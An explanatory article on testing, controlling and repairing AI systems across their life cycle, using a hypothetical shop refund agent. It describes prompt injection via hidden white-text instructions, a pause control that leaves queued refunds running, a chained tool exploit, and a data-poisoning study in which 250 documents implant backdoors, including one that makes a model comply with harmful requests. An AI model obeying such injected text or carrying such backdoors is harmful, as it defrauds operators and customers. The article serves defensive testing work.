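# Security testing, controllability and vulnerability repair across the life cycle of AI systems

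## What are security testing, controllability and repair in an AI system?

Security testing of an AI system is a deliberate search for ways to make the system do something its owner forbids. A system is controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene while it runs. Repair is any change that removes a weakness or keeps it from being exploited, whether in the part that learned from data or in the software around it. In practice the three depend on each other. When testers find a flaw, an operator has to restrict the system until someone fixes it and tests again. The methods come partly from computer security, which studies attackers, and partly from safety engineering, which studies accidents and developed around railways, aircraft and power plants.

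### The system and its model

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings (its weights) a computer adjusted by training on examples. The standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Under a companion document, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the complete system includes the equipment, programs, documentation, services and staff needed to run it. For a system built on a language model, these parts include the prompts (standing instructions in plain language), the data sources, the tools the model can call, the permissions on those tools, and the input and output filters. An agent is an AI system that takes actions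 through its tools rather than only answering in text.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in the shop's database and can pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. A member of staff approves larger refunds. The shop rents the model from a developer, but the shop's own engineers wrote the prompt, connected the database and the payment tool, and set the limit. A wrong refund can therefore start in the model, the prompt, the order records, the payment tool or the habits of the person who approves larger refunds, and a test of the model alone would miss most of these. *Fair by design* (2024), a paper on fairness in AI, similarly describes every learned model as one component of a larger system and its operating environment.

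### The life cycle

A life cycle is the development of a system from conception to retirement. ISO/IEC divide it into eight stages.

| Stage | What happens | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | An organisation decides what problem the system should solve and whether AI suits it | The shop decides to let an agent pay small refunds |
| Design and development | Engineers gather data, choose or train a model and build the system | Engineers write the prompt and connect the order database |
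| Verification and validation | Testers check the system against its specification and its intended use | Testers send it sample emails, some of them hostile |
| Deployment | The operator installs the system where it will work | The agent gets access to the real mailbox |
| Operation and monitoring | The system runs and the operator watches it | Staff read the log of payments |
| Continuous validation | Testers go on checking the running system | Staff compare a weekly sample of refunds with their own decisions |
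| Re-evaluation | The operator asks whether the goals and requirements still hold | The shop starts to sell furniture and reconsiders the $200 limit |
| Retirement | The operator withdraws or replaces the system | The shop cancels the agent's payment rights and archives its logs |

The phases are less strictly ordered than a table makes them look. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, notes in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the phases often repeat and need not happen in sequence, and that an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it runs. The OECD also lists data collection as a separate phase. This makes sense because, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), collecting data means choosing how to sample and label it, or silently accepting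 choices that someone else made earlier. The shop rents its model, so it has accepted many choices made by others.

Two of the later stages, continuous validation and retirement, are easy to underrate. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) quotes another ISO/IEC standard as saying that continuous validation applies even to a model that has stopped learning. Such a model still needs validation because customers, products and fraudsters continue to change. In *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025), a process model for factories, retirement includes archiving and the handling of data and other assets. Standard 22989 also places the replacement of a model by a newer version under retirement, whereas *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* places it under maintenance. The classification matters in practice because a company that treats a new model as maintenance may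 skip tests that it would run on a new system.

### Security, safety and reliability

Security is the ability to withstand an adversary, meaning someone who tries to make the system misbehave, steal from it or shut it down. Safety means avoiding harm from any cause. Reliability means consistently working as specified. Three bad weeks at the shop show how these can fail separately.

In the first week, a customer emails to complain about a lamp. Below the complaint, in white letters on a white background, is a "note from the payments team" ordering a goodwill refund of $190 on each of the customer's last nine orders. The agent treats the note as if the shop had written it and pays out $1,710, with each payment under the limit. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that a system reads, and the system follows them as if they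 came from its operator.

In the second week, an employee notices odd payments and presses the agent's pause button. The button stops the agent from opening new emails but doesn't stop refunds already waiting in the payment queue, and sixty more go out overnight. Even with a pause button, the staff have lost control of the system for some hours.

In the third week, 34 customers receive both their goods and a refund, although nobody has attacked the system. Couriers bring back parcels that they could not deliver, and the warehouse scans them in as "returned". The agent has instructions to refund returned goods, so it refunds them, and the warehouse then sends the parcels out again. This is an accident in which the scanner, the database and the agent all do what their makers specified. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls such cases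 system failures: parts that work correctly interact in a way that no one foresaw. It puts the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket in this class. A system made of reliable parts can therefore still be unsafe. A secure system is not necessarily useful either, since an agent that refused every refund would withstand the hidden note but would also turn away customers who were owed money.

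Writers in the field do not all define these terms the same way. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) separate safety from security by cause. Safety concerns accidental failures and security concerns intentional attacks, but they add that the consequences often overlap. A security breach can cause unsafe behaviour, and a weak safety mechanism can give an attacker a way in. Under the wider definition of safety used here, the stolen $1,710 is both a safety and a security problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers of critical systems treat safety as one part of "dependability", while AI researchers tend to use "safety" for everything they want from a system.

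Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued that work on security can also improve safety. He told Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, that if a method stops even a malicious attacker from causing an undesirable action, the system is even less likely to take that action on its own. This argument applies to actions that someone has already identified as undesirable. It doesn't help with the returned parcels, because the shop had told the agent to make exactly those payments, and a tester looking for attacks would have had no reason to check them.

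### Vulnerability, hazard, failure and incident

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to make a system break its security or safety requirements. The refund agent has one because it will follow instructions in the text of an email. A vulnerability can go unused for years. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a warehouse code that one program reads as "sent back by the customer" and another reads as "undelivered".

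ISO/IEC define a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required. Bloomfield and Rushby widen this to any departure from specified or implicitly expected behaviour. Their definition suits AI systems better because nobody writes down everything a refund agent should not do. Under it, the refund for a parcel already on its way back to the customer is a failure. An incident is an actual event in which a system caused harm or came close to it, such as the 34 double payouts, which have a known date and cost.

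Engineers of critical systems also trace what comes before a failure. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terminology, a fault, which may be a design mistake, produces an error, which is a wrong value or configuration inside the system, and the error may cause a failure. At the shop, the fault is the ambiguous code, the error is an order record with the wrong status, and the failure is the payment. Checking whether the customer has confirmed the return, after the error but before the failure, can catch the wrong record before the payment goes out. Some failures do less damage than others. A train that comes to a halt when it fails has failed safely, and so has an agent that passes a confusing case to a member of staff.

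### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Language models complicate every part of the usual routine for testing and repairing software. In that routine, a tester gives the program an input with a known correct answer and compares the program's output with that answer. The program usually returns the same output when the test is repeated. If the output is wrong, a developer finds the faulty line, corrects it and runs the tests again.

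A language model writes its output piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The agent can therefore make a payment the first time it reads an email and refuse the next time it reads the same one. If the agent obeys a hidden note once in a hundred readings, a tester who tries the note once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an attacker who sends it a thousand times can expect about ten payments.

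Emails are also harder to test than structured inputs. If customers typed the refund amount into a form, a tester could try zero, a negative number, $200 and $200.01, and be fairly sure of having covered the edge cases. Emails have no equivalent set of edge cases. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^50, or 10^200, possible fifty-word sequences. Nearly all are gibberish, but no one can list the rest or define the boundary between the safe and dangerous ones.

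Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so another engineer can read it and reason about cases that no test covered. A model's behaviour instead comes from training on a finite set of examples, which produces a mass of numbers that Bloomfield and Rushby call "opaque to detailed understanding". Testing alone cannot establish that a critical system fails less than once in a billion demands, so engineers also rely on near-complete understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby regard that understanding as infeasible for learned components at present. They would therefore trust such components as little as possible and surround them with simpler checks that engineers can fully analyse. Others try to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and automated examination. The two approaches can be combined, for example by having the payment tool enforce a $200 limit,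 as in the first approach, and training the model to ignore orders in emails, as in the second.

Repairing an AI system also differs from repairing ordinary software. If the payment tool let through $200.01, a developer would find the comparison in the code and fix it in a minute. The agent's habit of obeying emails comes from the model's weights rather than a line of code. The same weights enable the model to follow the shop's legitimate instructions, and further training to weaken the habit can alter other answers that used to be right.

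The older methods are still useful. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) found that the most frequent flaws in machine-learning software repositories were familiar ones: denial of service, improper checking of inputs, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allotted to it. They also assembled 93 threats specific to machine learning, 26 of them from ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on such systems), 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Attackers most often targeted testing, inference (the use of a trained model), training and data collection. Because more than half of the threats came from the literature, this ranking probably reflects what researchers study as much as what criminals do. Still, it supports the view that a check just before release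 comes too late for some attacks and too early for others. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* also builds on older methods, adapting established software-testing techniques to the life-cycle stages of standard 22989.

### Where the demand for lifelong testing comes from

The safety principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, is an early and much-quoted statement that AI systems should be safe and secure "throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so where feasible. The researchers Conn interviewed that year focused on the word "verifiably". John Havens of IEEE, an engineers' association, liked it because a certificate or checklist lets people who disagree about what "safe" means see what has been checked. The psychologist Joshua Greene was more doubtful. He said that mathematical proof may be impossible, and that steps which only make a good outcome likely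 may be too little where a small risk of catastrophe remains.

Governments took up the idea two years later. The OECD's Recommendation, adopted in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it that June. Under its principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, including under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. In May 2024 the OECD revised the text to address systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* now calls for mechanisms to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission such systems as needed. It leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to others.

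China began serious work on standards in the same year, and controllability was prominent from the start. On 31 May 2019, an alliance of Chinese AI companies and universities published a draft pledge that included the phrase "secure/safe and controllable", as translated in New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). The translation uses a slash because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* records that a national expert group used the same phrase in its principles that June and called for the capacity to assess the security of AI. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, worked on the technical detail. It published a white paper on AI security standards in December 2019, and SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese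 standardisation, counted 29 companies and institutions among the compilers, including Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba. TC260 then published a governance framework in September 2024. Early in 2025, according to SESEC (2025), it asked for comments on a draft system of standards that covers risks in models and algorithms, in data, in the surrounding systems and in use.

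## What is tested at each stage of the life cycle?

For each stage, a life-cycle test plan identifies a threat, a test for that threat, a record of the result and a condition that must be met before work moves on. Government agencies and standards bodies have published general plans of this kind. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* offers advice. The British and American cybersecurity agencies issued it in 2023 with partners in 16 other countries. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards organisation, covers similar topics in numbered requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the only one of the three with numerical pass marks, applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public.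 It took effect on 1 November 2025.

Some checks recur at several stages. According to *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, this repetition is intentional because the same safeguard has to work differently at each stage. For example, a check on where data came from covers the developer's training texts at one stage and the shop's order records at another.

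The table shows a possible plan for the refund agent. In the table, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger, such as a rare phrase, switches on. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file.

| Stage | Threat | Test | Record | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A customer's email steers the payment tool | Staff list every input that outsiders can write and every action it could lead to | Threat model | Each threat has a countermeasure, or a named manager accepts the risk |
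| Data | Someone has planted false cases among the past refunds that engineers use as examples | Staff trace each example to a real order | List of sources and dates | Every example has a known source |
| Components | A tampered software library reaches the shop's server | Engineers compare each file's hash with the published one | Inventory of components and versions | Every hash matches |
| Trained model | The rented model has a backdoor | The developer searches for one, and the shop runs its own sample emails | The developer's report and the shop's results | No unexplained behaviour, and the payment tool enforces its limits whatever the model does |
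| Release | The assembled agent obeys a forged note | Testers attack a copy of the system that holds no real money | Log with versions, attempts and failures | Failures stay below a maximum set beforehand |
| Update | A new model version brings back an old weakness | Testers repeat the release tests | Comparison of old and new results | The new version meets the release condition |
| Retirement | An old payment key still works | An engineer tries to pay one cent with it | Record of revoked keys and deleted data | The payment service rejects the key |

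### Threat modelling at design

Threat modelling means listing, before a system exists, who might attack it, through which input and why. ETSI requires developers and operators to do this and recommends that they include attacks specific to AI. Two of its examples concern privacy. In model inversion, an attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's outputs. In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

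The shop's engineers could start from a diagram of the agent and ask, for each arrow, who can write the data that passes along it. Anyone can write an email, and couriers and warehouse staff can change an order record. The engineers would also ask how an email could make the payment tool pay out more than $200. An attacker could split the sum, as the author of the hidden note did with nine refunds of $190. The countermeasure is a daily limit per customer, which is easy to add at this stage. NCSC and CISA recommend such restrictions on any AI component that can trigger actions, with fail-safes outside the AI where necessary.

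Engineers can also remove functions that the system doesn't need. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the refund agent doesn't need to process photographs, switching off image input removes a place where an attacker could hide instructions.

A design can pass this stage with unresolved threats. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. The weak point is the list of threats, because nobody later tests for a threat that is missing from it. Engineers alone would probably have missed the ambiguous "returned" code, which a warehouse worker could easily have explained.

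### Data poisoning and where the data came from

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. Some poisoning makes the model worse in general, while a backdoor attack lets it behave normally until a trigger appears. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

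Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. This implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they are trained on more data. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs about 260 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% of them would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

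Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each size the usual amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

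Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

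The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

The researchers also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and included examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In the fine-tuning test, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the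 clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, and a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result.

Researchers only partly understand why so few documents are enough. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text they are trained on. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned material, because putting many poisoned examples in the same step made the attack less efficient. Another likely reason is that clean documents do little to teach the model a different response to the trigger, because they don't contain it. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

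The result doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that developers do before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also studied simple behaviours, whereas a backdoor that made the refund agent pay whenever an email contained a certain phrase would be more complex and might need more examples.

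Even so, checking data by sampling can easily miss a small number of planted documents. The Standardization Administration of China tells companies to reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Assessors then read at least 4,000 random items of each data type, of which 96% must be acceptable, and run automated checks on at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must pass. If someone planted 250 documents among 100 million, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them, and one bad item would not fail the sample. An automated check of a tenth of the data would cover about 25 of them, but a filter that looks for incitement or discrimination is unlikely to flag a page that ends in gibberish.

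ETSI requires developers to document where public data came from, because it expects them to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record should contain at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned during a particular week, the developer can check whether the training data includes that page and which version was collected. Under the Chinese standard, assessors sample at least 1,000 items from the data a company collected itself, and every item must have a collection record.

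### Code, weights and third-party components

An attacker who cannot influence the training data may still be able to replace the finished model files. Some file formats for model weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. NCSC and CISA therefore advise treating third-party weights as untrusted code, by scanning them and first opening them in an isolated environment.

Hashes let users detect whether a model was replaced on its way from the developer. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so an engineer who downloads a model can compute its hash and check that it exactly matches the published one. NCSC and CISA recommend that developers compute hashes or digital signatures as soon as training ends, and ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share.

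A match proves only that the file is the one the developer published. If the developer trained on poisoned data, the published file already contains the backdoor and the hash will still match. The refund shop can't make this check because it rents its model through an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and never receives the file. It has to rely on what it can learn about the supplier. ETSI requires companies to investigate an outside provider before working with it, and to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. A company that chooses a poorly documented component has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protective measures.

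All of this depends on an inventory of the system's components. If a security researcher announces a flaw in a software library, the shop needs to know within hours whether the agent uses an affected version. The shop also needs an earlier, known-sound copy of the system to restore if necessary.

### Looking for a backdoor after training

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors because a backdoored model does well on them. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned examples, the models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their general ability hardly changed. The models also behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester can't tell when a guess is close. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion triggers, and a program that tried a thousand per second would need about 32 years to test them all.

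Instead of guessing, testers can search backwards from a suspicious behaviour for inputs that produce it, or look for traces of it in the model's internal calculations. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would need to know how often such methods find a backdoor when both its trigger and its effect are unknown. The poisoning study doesn't provide that figure, because Souly and colleagues tested no detector. They list detection after training among the defences that need further research.

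The Chinese standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further training, but it lacks a reliable measure of success. The assessor checks only whether the company has a technical plan for detection and records of having carried it out, so a company with both would pass even if its detector never found anything.

A developer could measure how well its detector works by planting backdoors in copies of the model and asking a team that doesn't know the triggers to find the backdoors. If the team finds 18 out of 20, a clean result on the real model is some evidence that it has no backdoor, at least of the same kind. Without such a trial, "no backdoor found" is weak evidence, so the shop has good reason to keep its payment limits outside the model, where a trigger phrase can't change them.

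### The release gate

A release gate is a point at which someone has the authority to block a release. ETSI in effect requires two gates. The developer must test a model or system before passing it on, and the operator must test it again before deploying it. The second test matters because the developer has never seen the operator's prompt, database or payment tool. ETSI also recommends independent testers with relevant skills. NCSC and CISA advise releasing a system only after an "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, such as standard benchmark tests and red teaming, but do not specify what result is good enough.

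The Standardization Administration of China is much more specific. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers 31 risks, from incitement to breaches of privacy, and update it every month. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks. They use two further sets of at least 300 questions each to test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

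These numbers make results comparable, but they measure only a model's written answers to a prepared list of questions. The standard allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. A refund agent could score 100% and still obey a hidden note telling it to issue a fraudulent refund, since a polite confirmation of that refund contains no forbidden content. The standard mentions injection attacks, but for these the assessors review the company's monitoring plans and logs.

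The shop has to write its own condition for the agent. The condition should state which version the testers attacked, which attacks they used, how many times they tried them, and how many failures the shop would accept. The agent should never make a payment above the hard limit, but it can make unnecessary referrals to staff fairly often. The shop should also have tested the pause button while refunds were waiting in the queue. If the managers choose the acceptable numbers of failures after seeing the results, they'll be tempted to choose ones that the agent has already met.

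### Which changes call for a new test

Five kinds of change can make an old result unreliable:

- New weights can alter any behaviour, so the whole set of tests has to run again.
- A new prompt can have side effects. If the shop adds "be generous to loyal customers", the agent may start to believe anyone who claims to be one.
- A new tool adds an action, and someone has to ask which inputs could lead to it.
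- A new data source adds people who can write what the agent reads. Product reviews, for instance, would let strangers reach it without sending an email.
- A new permission can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged and still raise the stakes. If the shop raises the limit from $200 to $500, each successful attack can cost more than twice as much.

NCSC and CISA warn that changes to data, models or prompts can alter a system's behaviour, and suggest treating major updates as new versions. ETSI recommends a new round of security tests for major updates, and requires companies to address the risks of any new setting. In China, companies must repeat their safety assessment after "important" updates. None of the three documents defines "major" or "important", so a company could call a new prompt minor. To avoid this, the shop could set a fixed rule to run its automated tests after every change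 and bring in human attackers whenever the agent gets a new tool, data source or permission.

The developer of the rented model may replace it overnight, and the shop's test results would then be for a model it no longer uses. NCSC and CISA recommend automatic updates by default, which close known holes quickly, but they also recommend preview access and versioned APIs. With a versioned API, the shop can stay on the old model until the new one has passed the shop's tests, although this leaves it exposed to the old model's flaws for a little longer.

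Re-testing only the part that changed isn't enough. Suppose the shop adds a tool that lets the agent update a customer's bank details. The new tool passes when tested alone because it accepts valid account numbers and rejects invalid ones. The payment tool has already passed because it pays no more than $200 and only to the account on file. The model, tested without tools, sometimes follows instructions hidden in an email, but the worst result is an odd reply. A thief then sends an email in another customer's name, with hidden instructions to change the bank details to the thief's own and issue a refund. The agent follows them, both tools work as they did in testing, and the refund goes to the thief's account.

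Each earlier test had relied on an assumption about the rest of the system. The payment tool was safe as long as the account on file belonged to the customer, and the new tool made that assumption false. The system failures that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which sound parts interact badly, arise in the same way. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, since ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testers can instead start from the worst outcomes, such as money going to a stranger, and check every route through the complete system that could lead to them.

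### Retirement

A retired system can still do damage if its access rights remain active. Nobody reads the old agent's logs any more, so a thief who found its payment key could use it unnoticed for longer than when the agent was in service. The first step is therefore to revoke the agent's keys and empty its payment queue. The test is to try each key and check that it no longer works.

Deletion is harder to verify, because an engineer can show that a file is gone from a particular server, but no test can show that no copy exists anywhere. The evidence depends on how complete and accurate the inventory of copies and backups is. The shop can't delete a model that it rents, but it can delete its prompt, its examples and any fine-tuned version, and ask the developer to confirm what happened to stored emails. A developer that has published its weights for download has even less control, because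 it can't recall other people's copies.

ETSI has two requirements for this stage. A company that shuts down a system must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. A company that transfers a model or training data to someone else must also dispose of these assets securely, because security problems can pass from one system to another. In both cases, the company must involve the people who control the permissions on the data. Neither requirement mentions keys. Deletion can also conflict with the need to investigate, because a customer may report a fraudulent refund months after the agent was shut down. The shop could move the payment logs to an archive that the agent's old accounts cannot open, and set a date for deleting them.

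### How the guidelines divide the work

NCSC and CISA divide their advice into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They mention retirement briefly, under plans for managing shortcuts taken during development. ETSI adds end of life as a fifth phase. The current version of its standard, V2.1.1 of December 2025, replaced a technical specification from April of that year and contains 13 principles. It assigns main responsibility for nearly all of them to the developer, the operator or the custodian of the data. The standard requires testing before release ("shall") but only recommends independent testers and new tests after a major update ("should").

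China's standards committee TC260 released AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version sorts its safety guidelines by life-cycle stage, while the 2024 version sorted them by who should follow them. The new version also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures across research and development, deployment, operation and use, including a way to return to an earlier version, checks of third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and logging. These examples have no thresholds. The Chinese pass marks come from the separate standard for generative services.

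| Check | NCSC and CISA | ETSI | Standardization Administration of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of training data | Recommendation to check and clean it | Duty to check and clean it | Pass marks of 96% (manual) and 98% (automated) |
| Backdoors | No separate check | Duty to record the origin of public data | Duty to inspect, which assessors judge from records |
| Components | Hashes or signatures | Hashes | Regular security audits |
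| Release | Recommendation to evaluate first | Duty of both developer and operator to test | At least 90% acceptable answers, and limits on wrong refusals |
| Updates | Treat major ones as new versions | Recommendation to test major ones as new versions | New assessment after important ones |
| Retirement | Part of life-cycle planning | Duty to delete securely | No separate requirement |

The only percentages in the table concern content, which assessors can sample and count. None of the three documents sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attack attempts. Under ETSI's standard, a shop could report that it had tested its agent before deployment whether it had tried ten hostile emails or ten thousand.

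## How do testers attack a finished system, and what do they find?

Testers can attack the computers that an AI system runs on, the model inside it, or the complete system with its tools and limits. Each kind of test finds flaws that the others miss, so a claim that a system "passed security testing" means little unless readers know which of these was tested.

### Servers, models and complete systems

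In a penetration test, a tester with the owner's permission tries to break into servers, networks and accounts, and shows what an intruder could do. At the shop, such a tester might find an old password that still opens the order database. AI systems need these tests as much as other software does, but the shop's servers could pass all of them and the agent could still pay out on forged notes.

In red teaming, testers play the attacker, often by trying to make an AI model produce something forbidden. Some red teams work on jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's refusals, for example to obtain hacking advice. Others work on prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate problems because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

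A test of the complete system checks whether a forbidden action goes through when an attack on the model succeeds. According to an advisory in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, companies confirm that the model refuses a bad request but never check whether the system would have carried it out if the model had complied. The advisory recommends simulating a model that complies with the attacker's request and confirming that other controls still block the action.

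Suppose a tester emails the refund agent to ask for a refund on an order that the shop has already refunded, and the model declines. This shows that the model resisted this email on this occasion, but it doesn't test the payment service, which never received a request. To test the service, an engineer has to bypass the model and send the fraudulent request directly. If the service rejects it, it will also reject the same request from a fooled model, as long as nobody changes the service's code or settings. The second finding is more useful to the shop because it holds however an attacker words the email.

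The same distinction applies to reading data. If the agent looks up another customer's order and then declines to reveal the address, the model has behaved well, but the database has still returned a record that it should have withheld.

### What counts as a penetration

Penetration testers have traditionally counted a success when they gain access to something they shouldn't, such as a server or a private file. The customer who hid a note in white letters only sent an email, which anyone can do, and the agent made the payments with its own valid rights, so by that standard the customer never penetrated the shop's system. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

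In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) define a system as penetrated when an attacker can feasibly induce model-driven behaviour that violates an operational objective under an explicit threat model. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack, such as no customer receiving two refunds for one order. The threat model states who the attacker is and what they can reach. Breaking into a server still counts as one way to cause the violation.

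Applied to the shop, the two definitions give different answers.

| Event | Older definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden note makes the agent pay nine refunds | No penetration | Penetration |
| A thief with a stolen password alters order records, and the agent pays | Penetration | Penetration |
| The warehouse scans undelivered parcels as "returned", and the agent pays | No penetration | No penetration, since nobody attacked |
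| A customer learns of the scanning flaw and refuses deliveries to exploit it | No penetration | Penetration |
| An intruder copies customers' addresses straight from the server | Penetration | Unclear, since the model played no part |

The new definition handles the hidden note and the refused deliveries better, but not the last row. Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard conventional penetration as a special case of their definition, but a theft that never touches the model doesn't fit their wording. A shop that used only the new definition could leave a serious break-in out of its report, so it makes sense to count both kinds of success.

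The new definition also depends on someone writing good objectives in advance. If the shop's only objective were "no refund above $200", nine refunds of $190 would not violate it. The definition doesn't set a fixed success rate for attacks either. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask whether the attacker can induce the behaviour "reliably enough", so testers can disagree about whether an attack that works once in 500 attempts counts.

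Their scheme for reporting results is useful whichever definition a tester prefers. It has five categories. The first two are a confirmed penetration and a penetration that works only under particular settings. The third is behavioural susceptibility, where an attacker can sway the model but no objective fails. The fourth is a quality problem, where the model makes an error but there is no feasible attack. The fifth is that the tester observed no penetration in the scenarios tried. If the agent requests a fraudulent refund and the payment service rejects it, a tester using this scheme would report behavioural susceptibility, while a tester using the older definition would report nothing.

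### One test from start to finish

Suppose the shop hires two testers for a week. They first agree on the scope, which is a copy of the agent with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. The developer's servers are out of scope because the shop has no right to attack them.

Next, the testers decide what the attacker knows and can reach. These testers get what any customer has: an account, an email address and a few past orders. They can't see the agent's prompt. Government testers sometimes get much more. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. Such access helps testers find weaknesses that an outsider would probably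 need longer to find.

The testers then write down the forbidden outcomes before sending anything. They choose two that someone else could check, because a requirement such as "the agent should be trustworthy" is too vague to test. The first is that the agent requests a payment that the shop's rules forbid. The second is that the payment service makes that payment.

They write 40 different emails and, because the model's output varies, send each one 25 times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. The agent requests a forbidden payment in 30 of them. The payment service rejects 24 for exceeding the customer's daily limit and pays the other six, all of which are for orders that the shop has already refunded.

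The testers also send 50 forbidden requests directly to the payment service. It rejects all 40 that exceed a limit but pays all 10 duplicate refunds. The duplicates get through because the service checks amounts but not whether an order has already been refunded. A developer can add that check in a few lines of code.

A program can easily judge these outcomes by comparing the payment log with a list of permitted refunds. Checking whether the agent's replies also misled customers would have required a person or another model to read them.

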